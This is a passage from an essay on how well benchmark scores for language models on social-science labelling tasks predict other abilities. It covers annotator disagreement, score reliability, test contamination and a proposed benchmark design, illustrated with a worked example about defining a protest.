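| Empathy | 0.41 |
| Toxicity | 0.36 |

The high correlations at the top of the table suggest that some of these tasks share a common factor too. The bottom three correlations are too low to distinguish from chance with only 19 models. The empathy and toxicity tasks both depend on information missing from the prompt, which could blur the rankings. This does not fully explain the low correlations, because the persuasion task has the same problem. Ibrahim and Zaki did not collect conventional benchmark scores for the same models, so we cannot tell from the table whether the common factor is general capability.

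No published study seems to have tested whether social-science scores predict performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) came closest, but it examined common-sense benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans gave 23 open models four multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge, such as how a person will probably react to an event. The same models then did eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what someone with a false belief will do. Three other benchmarks, covering grammar, science, and mathematics and logic, served as controls for general capability.

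The common-sense scores clearly predicted results on only two of the eight tasks: false beliefs and TRIP, which tests reasoning about physical events. Across all combinations of benchmark and task, correlations were weaker when the two concerned the same kind of reasoning than when they did not. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and the control benchmarks, no correlation was statistically significant, although a study of 23 models could easily miss a moderate one.

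They also tested prediction directly, by using five families of models to predict the scores of a sixth. The measure was:

R² = 1 − squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. Predicting accuracy on false beliefs from model size and the control benchmarks alone gave an R² of −0.28, and adding common-sense scores raised it to 0.48. On TRIP, the same addition raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. Common-sense scores can therefore improve predictions, at least for models from an unfamiliar family. But for sarcasm and CEI, another test of implied meaning, no combination of scores beat guessing the average.

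Short tests may explain some of these failures. CEI had only 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters. Still, knowing a benchmark's subject is not enough to know what its scores will predict.

A model that labels emotions well, for example, may still respond to them poorly. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, and found that those that recognised emotions well did not consistently do well in conversation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had 49 models talk with simulated users about problems such as grief and loneliness. The models scored lowest on knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1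 on this quality, on a ten-point scale, but only 0.32 points lower on average across all nine qualities.

When instructed to listen instead of solving the problem, GPT-5 scored 3.46 points higher, above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-5 could therefore still hold back, and the drop in its score shows a change in default behaviour. Testing it only without the instruction would have made the skill look missing. However, language models assigned these scores, which correlated only weakly with human ratings on real support conversations.

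### A separate skill or a noisy test?

A low correlation with conventional benchmarks may mean that a social-science task measures a separate skill, but unreliable scores have the same effect. A score is reliable to the extent that differences between models would recur with a new sample of texts and annotators. Random error lowers the correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

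Suppose a social-science task has a reliability of 0.5, a mathematics test has a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between them is 0.9. The observed correlation would be only 0.60, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a separate skill.

Comparing too few models makes the problem worse. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) ranked four models on several subjective datasets. The rankings for safety, toxicity and offensiveness correlated at 0.8 to 1.0 with one another, but at −0.2 to 0.4 with the ranking for politeness. Politeness may require something different from a model, but the pattern could also be chance, since two random rankings of four models have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

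Disagreement among people also limits the score a model can legitimately reach. Suppose everyone agrees on how to read 500 of 1,000 texts, and readers split 60 to 40 on the rest. If one typical reader supplies the gold labels, a model that always gives the majority reading will, on average, match all 500 clear texts and 300 of the contested ones, or 80% overall. To do better, it has to learn that reader's personal habits. Experts have habits too, so the same concern applies to the many BenCSSmark datasets that a single expert labelled.

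Adding more texts will not solve this, because annotators with a consistent habit still produce reliable scores. Researchers could instead have two groups of annotators label different texts with the same codebook. If the same models do better than their conventional scores predict on both groups' labels, the difference is unlikely to come from one group's habits. Researchers should also find the same difference on another concept before calling it a general skill.

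### Guarding against training on the test

A model trained on the test items may have memorised the labels. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that this problem, known as contamination, is widespread and grows with model size, because larger models memorise more. Restricting access to the test items does not fully prevent it, since people copy items into forums and other datasets that developers later use for training.

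Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tried to avoid contamination by using 11 datasets obtained from password-protected archives or directly from their authors. They turned the labels into 27 yes-or-no tasks and gave GPT-4 the original annotators' instructions where they could find them. They used 250 texts per task to improve the prompt, then tested the model on another 1,000.

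GPT-4's good performance on one category was a poor guide to its performance on another, even when the texts were the same. Its median F1 across the 27 tasks was 0.71, but its scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, so either most of the texts the model flagged were irrelevant or it missed more than half of the relevant ones. Two tasks on the same collection of political speeches had scores of 0.26 and 0.81.

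Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than in earlier studies because it had no memorised answers to draw on, but their tasks may also have been harder. For example, GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing between national, racial and religious identities, and with tasks that required working out the context of a conversation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing public and protected datasets of equal difficulty. The scores are weak evidence about current models, but testing on protected datasets is still useful.

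Keeping test items secret does not stop developers from training on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that differences in this training may explain why one family of models seems better than another. It proposes fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. When Zhang et al. did this in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a single factor explained nearly all the differences between models' scores.

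For contested categories, this remedy would change what the test measures. A few thousand labelled examples would teach every model the annotators' habits, including any rules missing from the codebook. The scores would then show how well a model learns from examples, but a social scientist who writes a new definition usually wants to know how well the model follows instructions.

Developers also have reasons to optimise for the score. Chatelain and colleagues accept that their benchmark could be subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They suggest continually adding new datasets. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses the problem as a game between developers. It defines a stable outcome as one where no developer could gain by changing strategy alone, and proves that current benchmarks have none. Under certain conditions, fine-tuning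 all models before the test produces a stable outcome that ranks them by their underlying quality.

### Can a benchmark measure ability at all?

Some critics doubt that any of these repairs is enough. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are unsuitable as a measure of general ability. People who practise the parts of an IQ test score higher, but their scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well. Fodor thinks this problem is worse for language models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly.

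Fodor adds that benchmark designers rarely check whether their scores predict anything useful. They often assume that tasks that require intelligence in people also require it in machines, though chess programs have long been a counterexample. Many datasets also contain bad labels. In one analysis that Fodor cites, 30% of the labels in a Google emotion dataset were wrong.

The third part of the argument is that models fail when a familiar task changes slightly. GPT-4, for example, solved nearly all the problems in one version of a false-belief test and none in two others. Most of Fodor's examples, including this one, involve old models, so they cannot show how fragile the models of late 2026 are. It is still useful to change a task slightly and check the answers again, for example by swapping definitions.

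The common factor partly answers Fodor. If high scores came mainly from memorising individual benchmarks, scores on five benchmarks could hardly predict scores on more than a hundred others so closely. But the prediction would also work if developers trained for all the popular tests at once, as in Epoch's second explanation. Results on other benchmarks cannot settle this, because the same training may have raised those scores too.

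Epoch therefore suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. BenCSSmark's more obscure tasks, such as finding political prophecies in French radio commentary, are good candidates. If the scores followed the factor closely, that would be evidence for a broad underlying ability, but the benchmark would add little to existing rankings. A weak relationship would be more useful to developers, unless noisy labels caused it.

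### Designing a more informative test

A test to separate these explanations would need texts written after the models' release and unpublished labels. Using a company's model usually means sending the company the texts, so organisers should use each set for one round, then publish it and write a new one.

Each concept would need a full codebook and at least two competing definitions, also written after the models' release. If the correct label for the same text changes with the definition, a model cannot succeed by remembering what usually counts as a protest. Before the test, people outside the project should try to apply the codebook without help. Tai and Li treat a passage in the rules as defective only if it causes the same problem in most of the disputed texts they review, which helps separate faulty wording from isolated mistakes.

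Five trained annotators could then label every text independently under each definition. Other trained annotators should take the test under the same conditions as the models, to measure the human ceiling. A model might still exceed it, because individual people make slips that a majority vote removes. With 500 texts and two definitions, the first group would produce 5,000 labels, which would take about 83 hours at a minute each, not counting training.

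Clear and contested texts need separate scores, because the model should match the agreed label on clear texts but predict how annotators will divide on contested ones. Five matching labels do not guarantee that a text is clear. If one trained person in five would read it differently, five annotators will still all agree about 33% of the time. With ten annotators, that falls to about 11%, so collecting extra labels for a random sample of the apparently clear texts would show roughly how many are actually contested.

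The organisers should also report each task separately. In simulations for *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing the mix of questions in a test was enough to change which models ranked highest. A model could get a high overall score by being good at whichever task had the most texts.

To test the broader claim, the organisers would have to name the other work in advance, such as deciding which complaints an unfamiliar refund policy covers. They would need results on that work and on conventional benchmarks for the same models. As in Gevers and Daelemans's study, they could predict the results for one family of models from the others:

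added value = R² with conventional and social-science scores − R² with conventional scores alone

A clearly positive value that recurred with new models would support the claim. Even if the value were near zero, social scientists could still use the test to choose a model for labelling.

### One report under three definitions

Suppose a local newspaper publishes this report after a model is released: "Forty nurses gathered outside the regional health office on Tuesday to object to the closure of a children's ward. They left after an hour." The model and five trained annotators decide whether it describes a protest under each of three definitions.

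| Definition | Annotators' labels | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 people gather in public to object to a decision | 5 yes | No |
| At least 50 people gather in public to object to a decision | 5 no | Yes |
| At least 3 people gather in public to object to a decision, but not to one by their own employer | 3 yes, 2 no | None |

A model that answers "yes" all three times is wrong under the 50-person definition. The report gives the number of people, the rule is explicit, and every annotator applied it the same way, so the error can't come from an unclear text or codebook. The model probably used the ordinary meaning of "protest".

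A follow-up question about how many people attended would help identify the cause. If the model answers "forty" and still calls the event a protest, it read the report correctly but did not apply the rule. If it answers "four hundred", it misread the report. A single error could be a slip, so the organisers would need to see the same failure across many reports and with reworded instructions.

Under the definition that excludes disputes with an employer, neither answer is a failure, because readers can't tell from the report whether the health office employs the nurses, and the codebook has no rule for cases where that information is missing. A 99% probability for "yes" would be a warning sign, but five annotators are too few to prove that probability wrong on one text. The organisers would have to check whether the model is equally confident on many texts that people disagree about.

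They could also add a rule that a gathering counts unless the report identifies the employer as its target. The correct answer would then be "yes", and trained annotators should agree on it. If the annotators agreed and the model still answered "no", a missing rule could no longer explain the error.
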